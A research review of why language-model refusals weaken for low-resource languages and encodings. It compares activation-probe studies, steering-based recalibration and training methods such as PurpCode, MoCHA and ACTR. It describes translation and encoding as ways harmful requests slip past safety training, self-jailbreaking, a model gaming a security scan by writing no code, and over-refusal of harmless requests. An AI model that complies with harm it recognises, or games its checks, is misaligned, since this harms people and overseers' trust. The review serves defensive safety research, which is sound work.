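*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extended PolyRefuse from 14 languages to 23 and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, seven medium-resource languages each make up between 0.1% and 1%, and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%. The paper tested three models with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language.

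| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Refusal selectivity fell from an average of about 87 points in high-resource languages to 34 in low-resource ones, but results varied widely by model and language. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests and Qwen only 22.9%. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

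GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers and agreed with human labels on 555 of 600. Most of its mistakes were non-refusals that it counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower. It was also instructed to count garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so the 56% of harmful requests that models did not refuse in low-resource languages include some that produced nothing useful.

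### How a shift in scores can cause failures

Aziz and colleagues calculated a harm direction from only the ten high-resource languages, then tested whether scores along that direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages. They measured this with the AUC, the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless request in which the harmful request scores higher. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering every score in a language by ten would not change it.

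In this invented example, a model refuses any request that scores above 5.

| Language | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | AUC | Harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 6, 7, 7, 9 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| Low-resource language | 1.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 5.5 | −1, 0, 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.96 | 1 of 5 |

In the low-resource language, the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one in 24 of the 25 pairs. But four of the five harmful requests score below the refusal threshold of 5, so the model does not refuse them. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would make the model refuse four of the five harmful requests and none of the harmless ones.

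The real scores looked much like this. In low-resource languages, the AUC was mostly above 0.85 and never close to chance, but the scores of harmful requests shifted down. Aziz and colleagues concluded that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

A high AUC could be misleading if it comes mainly from requests the model already refuses. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that internal monitors did no better than models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. It also cites earlier work in which monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones, apparently because explicit requests are easier both to flag and to refuse. This objection doesn't explain Qwen's results in Amharic. A classifier that read Qwen's activations flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic requests, but Qwen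 refused only 4.4%, so nearly all the flagged requests must have been ones it didn't refuse.

### Recalibration with 32 examples

If the scores have only shifted, a few examples in the target language should be enough to correct the threshold. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's activations for requests in the high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. When the classifier flagged a request, their method pushed the model towards refusing, without retraining it. The table shows average selectivity in the six low-resource languages.

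| Model | Unmodified | No target-language examples | 32 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

Two rival methods were tested with the same examples. CAST scored 33.6, no better than leaving the models unchanged. AdaSteer scored 6.8 and made the models refuse more than half of harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues had adapted both methods to the task, so the original developers might get better results with them.

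Qwen and Gemma improved without any target-language examples, which is good evidence that these models represent harm similarly across languages. Llama got worse until it had the examples, so its scores evidently shift in ways that can't be predicted from high-resource languages.

The repaired models still refused only 67.2% of harmful requests in low-resource languages. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 93.7% of the remaining failures. In Qwen, the classifier had flagged the harm in 67.8% of the remaining failures, but pushing the model towards refusal had not worked. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types. These figures describe the classifier rather than the model, and a better classifier might have found harm that this one missed. But they suggest that a new threshold can't fix every failure, especially in Qwen.

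The team also tried the method on requests that Indonesian speakers had written or edited to reflect local harms. Refusal rates rose from 6–16%, depending on the model, to 60–89%. The classifier missed only about 5% of these requests, so it can't have been relying solely on quirks of machine translation. The results cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether refusals of harmless requests also rose.

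### A harder comparison

The harmless requests in PolyRefuse are so unlike the harmful ones that a classifier could separate the two groups without detecting harm. Paras Balani and Subhrakanta Panda tested this in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained classifiers on two models' activations for English prompts and applied them to nine other languages. The easy test compared harmful AdvBench prompts with ordinary instructions. The hard test used XSTest, in which the safe and unsafe prompts resemble each other.

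| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The AUC for Amharic dropped almost to chance. In the easy test, even the length of a prompt gave an AUC of 0.688, compared with 0.534 in the hard one. (The paper's description of the hard test is muddled and calls both halves safe, but the numbers of prompts match the unsafe and safe parts of XSTest.)

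Qwen's AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu but only 0.019 in Vietnamese. Poor translation is probably not the main cause, because prompts in both languages survived translation back into English about equally well. How models split words into tokens may matter more. Qwen needs about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, which could weaken the signal at the end of a request. But Hindi also needs many tokens, and its AUC fell much less.

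Balani and Panda argue that models' internal representation of harm weakens in low-resource languages. On this account, the recalibration worked because even a weak signal can separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The recalibration might work much less well on requests from defenders, which resemble harmful ones.

A classifier trained in English may miss a signal that takes a different form in Amharic, so its failure there wouldn't show that the model lacks the information. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained separate classifiers in each language on pairs of prompts with matching structure, and found AUCs of at least 0.85 in most languages but close to chance in Yoruba and Zulu. Models therefore seem to recognize harm in some languages where they often fail to refuse, and to miss it in others.

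The evidence that models recognize the harm is stronger in languages they know fairly well. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. It compared each malicious prompt with a harmless twin in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle layers, the directions for harm in English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction and came mostly in later layers. In those layers, the parts of the model most associated with harm differed between languages. So Sarvam can recognize harm in much the same way in English and Tamil but turn that recognition into a refusal less reliably in Tamil.

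### Weak separation in Bashkir and Tajik

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, by Anastasiia Ivanova, seems at first to support the opposite explanation. Ivanova sent translated PolyRefuse prompts to Qwen2.5-14B and used the silhouette score to measure how well harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters.

| Language | Compliance with harmful prompts | Separation (silhouette score) |
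|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

The three languages with the weakest separation also had the most compliance, as one would expect if the model failed to recognize the harm. But Ivanova measured separation at layer 30, which the method had selected for English. Bashkir's refusal direction resembled the English one most closely at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at around layers 20 to 25. Ivanova concludes that both languages have some signal related to refusal at a different depth. The scores at layer 30 may therefore understate how well the model recognizes harm.

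The limits on how well the English refusal direction transfers to other languages also suggest that models recognize the harm but fail to refuse. Strengthening that direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The push towards refusal was the same whether or not the model had recognized the harm, so poor recognition alone can't explain why the push worked less well in those two languages.

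These results cover one model and a few languages, so it is hard to say how far they generalize. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which may be why Qwen handled it better. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. If some Bashkir prompts were badly translated, the model may have failed to recognize harm because the translation had removed it.

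### How much of the English signal survives

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoDNA, a dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It builds on Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that models should decline. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each question, then wrote a second version that sounded natural in the local culture.

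The team subtracted the average activations for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones. If the difference is r_en in English and r_ℓ in another language, the share of the English signal that survives is

$$\text{Retained component} = 100 \times \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}}$$

The retained component is the gap between harmful and harmless requests in the low-resource language as a percentage of the same gap in English, with both measured along the English direction. In the invented example, the average English scores were 7 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, a gap of 6. The averages in the low-resource language were 3.5 and 0.5, a gap of 3, so the retained component is 50%. The next table gives the results for the literal translations at layer 16.

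| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the 12 figures are below 10%, and half are negative. The localized versions gave similar results.

The retained component can be small because the gap has shrunk or because it points in another direction. The component equals the cosine similarity of the two differences multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. This is 0.46 × 0.59, or 27%, for Swahili in Llama, and 0.14 × 0.60, or about 9%, for Twi in Qwen. The gap shrank by about the same proportion in both cases, so Twi's lower figure comes from the change in direction.

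The choice of safe prompts may explain part of that difference. The English ones came from a collection made for safety research, the Twi ones from a set of parallel English and Twi texts, and the ones in the other three languages from general collections of instructions. If the safe prompts were questions in English and statements in Twi, for example, subtracting them would add a difference between questions and statements that is unrelated to harm. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama and Mistral had very different results on the same Swahili prompts.

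Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal phrase. The estimate averaged about 1%, but this isn't a refusal rate, since a model can refuse in other words. Refusing would not always be right either, since one of the Hausa prompts asks whether a business can sue a competitor that defames it online. The estimate was highest in Hausa, at 3.6%, although Hausa retained almost none of the English signal, so the amount of signal retained doesn't seem to predict refusal very well.

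### Whether the three studies conflict

The AUC can be high even when the retained component is low. If the harmful requests in the invented low-resource language all scored 1.1 and the harmless ones all scored 0.5, the gap would be only 10% of the English gap, but every harmful request would still score higher than every harmless one. The AUC can also be high when the silhouette score is low, because the silhouette score depends on more than the harm direction.

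The negative figures are harder to reconcile. They mean that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. Oppong and colleagues report negative figures for Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic and Swahili, but Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above chance for the same model in both languages. The two studies also used nearly the same layers, 16 and 15.

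The safe prompts are the most likely reason. Aziz and colleagues avoided differences between collections by using translations of the same harmless prompts in every language, so their result is more convincing on this point. The figures from Kompella and Mahajan also suggest that matched prompts make a large difference. They imply a retained component of roughly 53% to 60% for the Indian languages, although Sarvam is much better at those languages than Qwen is at Amharic.

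The three studies agree more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Oppong and colleagues suggest that models represent the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal, and Aziz and colleagues suggest much the same. Ivanova found signs of a signal at other layers. These findings and the harder comparison suggest that models often fail to act on harm they recognize in languages they know moderately well, and that in languages such as Amharic and Yoruba they may often miss the harm too.

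All three studies used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Kompella and Mahajan found that a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-30B, complied with 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages, compared with 7% in English. The prompts in the three studies also cover mostly general harms, and none of them reports separate results for harmful code requests.

### Models that don't understand the request

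A model may also fail to refuse because it barely understands the request. Aziz and colleagues gave their models a translated multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The unmodified models scored between 23.0% and 34.5% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. An exam tests knowledge as well as comprehension, but such low scores cast doubt on how well the models understood these languages.

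*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested comprehension more directly. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2% of requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that an automated judge had marked as not harmful, only 40% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

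Native speakers who read the LoDNA answers found similar problems. Qwen's Amharic was severely corrupted, and it sometimes answered Twi prompts in French. The main text of Oppong and colleagues' paper describes one Swahili answer by Mistral as a case where the model clearly understood the request and complied, but a note in the appendix says that it failed to understand one version and partly understood the other. Since the same team read one answer both ways, it is risky to infer from an answer alone that a model recognized the harm.

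### An experiment on code requests

To find out which failure affects code requests, researchers would need pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) used such pairs for general requests, with the same topic and similar framing within each pair, and distinguished authorized defensive work from harmful actions. For code, both requests could ask for a program that copies a folder every night. In one, the user would say that the folder is theirs, and in the other, that its owner has not agreed. Native speakers would translate each pair into several high-, medium- and low-resource languages.

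The harmless request can also test comprehension. If a model writes a working backup program from the Amharic request, it understands enough Amharic to do the task. The researchers would then train a classifier on the model's activations in some languages and test it in the others. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) similarly trained classifiers to distinguish secure from insecure code in three programming languages and tested them on a fourth.

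The most informative figure would be the AUC for distinguishing harmful requests from their harmless counterparts, counting only the harmful requests that the model answered with working code.

| Result in the low-resource language | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model writes the harmless programs; its AUC is close to 0.5 | It misses the harm |
| The model writes the harmless programs; its AUC is about as high as in English | It recognizes the harm and complies |
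| The model can't write the harmless programs | It doesn't understand the language well enough |

A high AUC would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of a 501-billion-parameter model. The classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages at a setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. Cyber harm can therefore be detected from a very large model's activations. However, the team trained the classifier on more than a million labelled passages, and it could have learned patterns that play no part in the model's decisions.

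Researchers could ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether each request is harmful. If the model identifies a request in Amharic as harmful but still writes the program when asked, it can recognize the harm but doesn't refuse. This test doesn't require access to the model's activations, so outside researchers could run it on commercial models.

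## Whether training protects forms of request it never included

Developers can add refusals in more languages and formats to a model's training data, but they can't include every form a request might take. The reliability of safety training therefore depends on how well refusals transfer from the forms it includes to those it leaves out. Researchers have reported much better transfer since 2024, though mostly for general harms rather than code.

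### Multilingual fine-tuning in 2024

An early attempt to extend refusal to more languages had discouraging results. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, translated harmful AdvBench prompts into 18 languages and sent them to GPT-4. They sorted the responses into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant text, then calculated a harmful rate:

$$\text{Harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful answers}}{\text{harmful answers} + \text{refusals}}$$

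This rate averaged about 1% in nine high-resource languages and 30% in nine low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. It excludes irrelevant responses, which made up about a quarter of all responses in the low-resource languages.

The team then tried to close the gap in Llama-2-7B, starting from the version without safety training. They used HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about which of two answers is better, in English and in translation into nine other languages, five of them low-resource. They first fine-tuned the model on good answers, then used reinforcement learning with scores from a reward model trained on the translated judgements. The table compares the results with Llama-2-chat, Meta's own assistant.

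| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Relevant responses, high-resource | Relevant responses, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, untrained for safety | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| After multilingual fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Llama-2-chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

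Fine-tuning helped twice as much in the high-resource languages as in the low-resource ones, and reinforcement learning then undid much of the improvement in both groups. The reward model was probably the cause. It picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

Shen and colleagues suspected that the problem began in pretraining. The original model was about equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages, and the gap appeared only after safety training, even though the team had balanced the safety data across languages. Fine-tuning on a low-resource language alone didn't help either. A model that has seen very little Igbo may not understand it well enough to learn from refusals written in it.

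Their direct test of this explanation is less convincing. They gave the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on text in many languages. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points.

The harmful rate also overstates the gap for this small model. After fine-tuning, only 28.2% of its responses to low-resource prompts were relevant, and 70.6% of those were harmful, so it gave harmful answers to about 20% of all low-resource prompts. The same calculation gives about 22% for high-resource prompts.

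Multilingual fine-tuning has worked much better on newer models, such as the Llama-3.1-8B that Miao and colleagues trained. This fits the pretraining explanation if the newer model had seen more text in those languages, but the training data and method also differed.

### Written rules and reasoning

In this kind of fine-tuning, a model must infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a four-step method for teaching a model the rules themselves. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

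1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It shows the model a request along with the written safety rules for that kind of request. The model reasons about the rules and then answers. Another model, which can also see the rules, filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model has to learn to recall the rules.
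4. In reinforcement learning, the model earns higher rewards for answers that follow the rules, according to a grader that can see them.

This could help with unfamiliar forms because the model can restate a request in familiar words before deciding whether to comply. For example, given a request in Swahili to rename photographs, it might write in English what the user wants and find that no rule forbids it. In an example published by OpenAI, its o1 model decoded an encoded request in its reasoning, identified that the user wanted to avoid detection by the police, and refused.

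According to OpenAI, the method generalizes strongly to situations outside the training data, and o1 improved on earlier models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But the announcement gives no figures for encoded or non-English requests excluded from training, and a single example can't show how often the model succeeds. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because o1 also differs from GPT-4o in reasoning at length.

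*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) similarly found that training a model directly on refusals made it rely on superficial shortcuts, as the wording view predicts. Training it to reason from safety guidelines improved its responses to unfamiliar attacks.

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models with reasoning switched on and off to isolate its effect. The table shows how often the models responded safely to harmful prompts in English and, on average, in eight other languages.

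| Model | Reasoning off: English, other languages | Reasoning on: English, other languages | Gap, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 4B | 97.1%, 67.3% | 97.4%, 78.0% | 29.8 → 19.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.5%, 88.9% | 95.9%, 93.2% | 5.6 → 2.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0%, 91.3% | 95.9%, 93.7% | 4.7 → 2.2 points |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 95.7%, 93.0% | 95.8%, 91.4% | 2.7 → 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.8%, 91.1% | 97.2%, 94.6% | 4.7 → 2.6 points |

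Reasoning narrowed the gap in four of the five models, and by about half in the three Qwen models. It made little difference in English, where the models already responded safely almost every time. These figures count safe responses rather than refusals, so a garbled answer may have counted as safe. They also don't measure whether reasoning made the models refuse more harmless requests in the other languages.

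Reasoning can also weaken refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that reasoning models trained on harmless math or coding problems began to justify answering harmful requests in their reasoning, for example by assuming that the user had a good reason. Given a request to copy someone's folder every night, such a model might assume that the owner had agreed. Developers who train a model to reason about code may therefore also have to train it to reason about safety.

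### Training on harmful code requests

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, adapted deliberative alignment to programming. They wanted a model that would refuse to help with malicious activity and write code without security flaws.

In the first stage, rule learning, a model is given safety rules and hints about likely flaws, then writes answers. The rules also specify what is allowed, such as explaining a security concept. The team keeps the answers that pass automatic checks and fine-tunes the model on them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt. A program scans Python code for flaws, test cases check whether the code works, and a language model judges whether an answer would help with malicious activity. Training also includes basic security questions that the model should answer, as a check on over-refusal.

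At first, an answer earned 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. The model then learned that it could pass the security scan by writing no code at all. Liu and colleagues responded by reserving the full reward on secure-coding tasks for secure code and giving a refusal 0.8. The training method compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

$$\text{Advantage} = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

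Training makes a kind of answer more likely when its advantage is positive. Suppose the prompt asks for a program that sends birthday greetings by email, and the model writes one secure program, one refusal and two flawed programs. The rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.2, 0.8, −1.0 and −1.0. Training would make refusal more likely, although the request is harmless. If the model instead writes three secure programs and one refusal, the advantages are about 0.6 for each program and −1.7 for the refusal. Training therefore favours refusal only while the model is bad at the task. In a programming language that the model writes poorly, the same reward could encourage over-refusal, but Liu and colleagues concentrated on Python.

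PurpCode-32B's developers report that the model was safer than o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on cybersecurity tests, and that their training reduced over-refusal both in general and on security questions. "Safer" here covers both refusing malicious requests and writing secure code. These aims can conflict. In one example, the model refuses to write an email program because the user has told it to ignore security, although secure code would have served an honest user better.

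PurpCode is weaker evidence about forms of request that training never included. The team prepared about 24,000 plain prompts asking for help with malicious activity and another 17,500 disguised ones. Good results on disguised requests may therefore reflect training on similar disguises.

Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025), in *MoCHA*, fine-tuned nine open models on about 10,000 malicious coding prompts, some in a single message and others spread over a conversation. The prompts covered 12 categories of malware. The team held back a thirteenth, logic bombs (programs that do damage once some condition is met), for testing, and also used four outside test sets. The next table gives averages across the nine models.

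| Test | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Gain | Gain stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same categories as training | 27.5% | 55.2% | 27.7 points | Not given for this group |
| Logic bombs, absent from training | 17.1% | 40.0% | 22.9 points | Not given for this group |
| MaliciousGPT | 58.5% | 83.7% | 25.2 points | 32.4 |
| RMCBench | 29.8% | 51.6% | 21.8 points | 28.1 |
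| HarmBench | 78.3% | 90.9% | 12.6 points | 16.2 |
| AdvBench | 98.4% | 100% | 1.6 points | 2.0 |

The paper's headline result is an increase of "up to 32.4%" on outside tests. This figure is the average gain, in percentage points, on MaliciousGPT, a small test. It appears to be a mistake, because all four stated gains on outside tests match the total for the nine models divided by seven instead of nine. Dividing by nine gives an average gain of 25.2 points on MaliciousGPT.

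The corrected results are still good evidence that refusal can spread beyond the training data. The gain on logic bombs was more than four-fifths of the gain on familiar categories. The gain on RMCBench is perhaps more impressive, because another team wrote those prompts from real malware. But a new category of malware changes what the user asks for rather than the form of the request, and the experiments didn't vary the human language.

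Some of the increase may also be over-refusal. The team checked that the models could still solve ordinary programming problems, but these are very different from a defender's question about malware. Without refusal rates for harmless security requests, we can't tell how much better the models became at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Languages left out of training

Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA tested transfer between languages in a filter outside the model that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They adapted the culturally specific examples in an English safety dataset, translated it into other languages, and trained versions of the filter on 2 to 12 languages. They then tested every version on the same 17 languages.

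The first version, trained on English and Hindi, had an F1 score of 79.1 on the team's own test prompts. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised the score to 84.3, but training on 12 languages raised it only to 85.3. On another team's prompts, the three versions scored 70.7, 78.6 and 79.0, respectively. A few varied languages apparently produced most of the improvement, although the extra languages may also have added training data.

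These averages include the training languages, so they don't measure transfer alone. But going from 4 to 12 training languages moved eight of the 17 languages from unseen to seen, and the average on the team's own prompts rose by only one point. If the filter had been much worse in unseen languages, the average should have risen more. The five languages that no version was trained on were Czech, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, which all have far more text available than Amharic or Yoruba.

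Training in English alone was less effective than training on translations. An earlier NVIDIA filter trained in English scored 63.9 on the team's prompts in nine languages, while a version built on the same base model and trained on plain translations scored 84.8.

Unlike a filter, which only has to label text, a model also has to respond safely when it detects a risk. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, studied models whose reasoning is often in English even when the request is in another language. These models sometimes identified a risk in their reasoning but still gave an unsafe answer. Qwen3-8B did this on 14.0% of Nepali AdvBench-x prompts and none of the English ones.

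The team replaced the model's reasoning on each request with its reasoning on the English version of the same request. Across six languages on MultiJail, the rate of unsafe answers only fell from 16.1% to 16.0%. The main problem was evidently that the model failed to use its reasoning, not that the reasoning was poor. This agrees with earlier evidence that models often recognize that a request in another language is harmful and still comply.

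The training method rewards a model when its answer agrees with its reasoning, even if the answer is harmful. It can therefore work only if the model's reasoning usually identifies the harm already. The team trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B on harmful requests in Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali, changing only parameters that seemed to connect reasoning with answers. They then tested both models on MultiJail in four other languages.

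| Language | Qwen3-8B, unsafe answers before → after | Gemma4-12B, unsafe answers before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62.9% → 1.3% | 8.3% → 3.5% |
| Javanese | 12.7% → 0.6% | 10.8% → 8.6% |
| Bulgarian | 11.8% → 1.0% | 10.8% → 5.4% |
| Vietnamese | 6.7% → 2.2% | 7.6% → 5.1% |
| Average of the four unseen languages | 23.5% → 1.3% | 9.4% → 5.6% |
| Average of English and the six training languages | 15.5% → 1.6% | 7.9% → 1.7% |

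Qwen became about as safe in the unseen languages as in the familiar ones, though more than two-thirds of the average improvement came from Swahili. Gemma improved less in the unseen languages, where its unsafe answers fell by two-fifths, compared with almost four-fifths in the familiar ones. Unlike recalibration, which used a few examples per language, this method needed none in the new language, but Gemma's results suggest that a few might still help.

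The choice of parameters mattered mostly for over-refusal. Training the same number of randomly chosen parameters made both models nearly as safe, but they then refused about half of the safe prompts in XSTest (52.0% for Qwen and 46.8% for Gemma), compared with 6.4% and 4.8% with the selected parameters. XSTest's prompts are in English, so, as with Miao and colleagues' training, these results don't show whether over-refusal rose in Swahili.

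Zhang and colleagues and the CultureGuard team both used general harms rather than harmful code. For code, the nearest evidence is still MoCHA's transfer to new malware and new test sets. A combined experiment would train a model on harmful and harmless code requests in a few languages and test it on both kinds in other languages.

### Encodings and more capable models

The number of human languages is finite, but anyone can invent a new encoding, so a developer could never collect refusals in every possible encoding.

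More capable models can read more encodings. This should widen the gap between what they can read and what their safety training covers if the mismatched-generalization account is right, but it should help them recognize the harm if the shared-concept view is right.

Both could be right at different levels of ability. Let d be the share of encoded requests that a model deciphers, and r the share of those that it then refuses. If it answers all the others correctly, the share of harmful requests that receive a usable answer is

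$$d\,(1-r)$$

The table applies this to three invented models. It assumes that a model never refuses a request that it can't read.

| Invented model | Deciphers (d) | Refuses what it deciphers (r) | Refusal rate (d × r) | Usable harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% |
| Stronger | 90% | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| Strongest | 95% | 95% | 90% | 5% |

The refusal rate rises with each successive model, but the number of usable harmful answers peaks in the middle. A test that measured only refusals would make the weak model look the most dangerous. A developer who measured only usable answers might be satisfied with the weak model, then find that its successor was far less safe.

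GPT-4's 2024 results in low-resource languages resemble the middle row but are less extreme. It gave relevant responses to about 74% of the prompts and refused about 70% of those, so about 22% of all prompts received a harmful answer. In high-resource languages, where nearly all its responses were relevant, about 1% did.

A reasoning model can decipher the whole message before answering, as o1 did in OpenAI's example, but the ACTR results suggest that its answer may still contradict its judgement.

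An outside filter may be unable to read an encoding that the model can, but a check on the output can still examine the finished program. A developer could instead train the model to refuse anything encoded, but it would then refuse legitimate requests from programmers, who often work with encoded text. To measure this trade-off, a tester could leave one encoding out of training, then use it for both harmful and harmless requests.

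### Refusals and outside blocks in current models

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that compares dozens of models. The index combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold when a user tries to get around them. It covers harms including offensive hacking, and excludes subjects on which the right response is a matter of judgement.

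For each type of harm, the index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones. Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight, so the score doesn't simply rise and fall with refusal selectivity, as an ordinary average would. Of two models with the same selectivity, the stricter one tends to score higher. The extra weight makes sense for harms with no legitimate use, but less sense for malware, which defenders have to study.

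The index tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without any outside safety filter. This realistically reflects what a determined user would face, but a closed model may score higher because an outside filter blocked some requests, not because its safety training generalizes better.

Such blocks can account for most of the refusals a test records. *RefusalBench* sent identical biology prompts to 19 leading models in May 2026 and recorded refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's service, 99.8% carried the same reason code. *RefusalBench* attributes this to the route by which users reach the model rather than to the model's assessment of each request. If a tester translated those prompts and the refusal rate fell, the cause might be a filter that works poorly in the new language, which retraining the model would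 not fix.

Other recent tests show large differences between developers. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the safeguards of two leading models withstood its tests on chemical, biological and cyber attacks, while those of two others failed. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of defeating GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse and a 5.7% chance of defeating Gemini 4 Neon's.

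The newest multilingual results seem to contradict each other. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed models to MultiJail prompts in ten languages. Of these configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. It also found that models refuse different types of harm mainly through a shared mechanism, which gives some reason to expect that safety training on general harms would help them refuse harmful code requests.

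In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. When a model had answered a request safely in English, it answered the translated request unsafely 21.9% to 44.4% of the time on average, depending on the model. The larger set of languages may partly explain why these results differ from Koyejo's, since it probably includes many that developers have never used in safety training.

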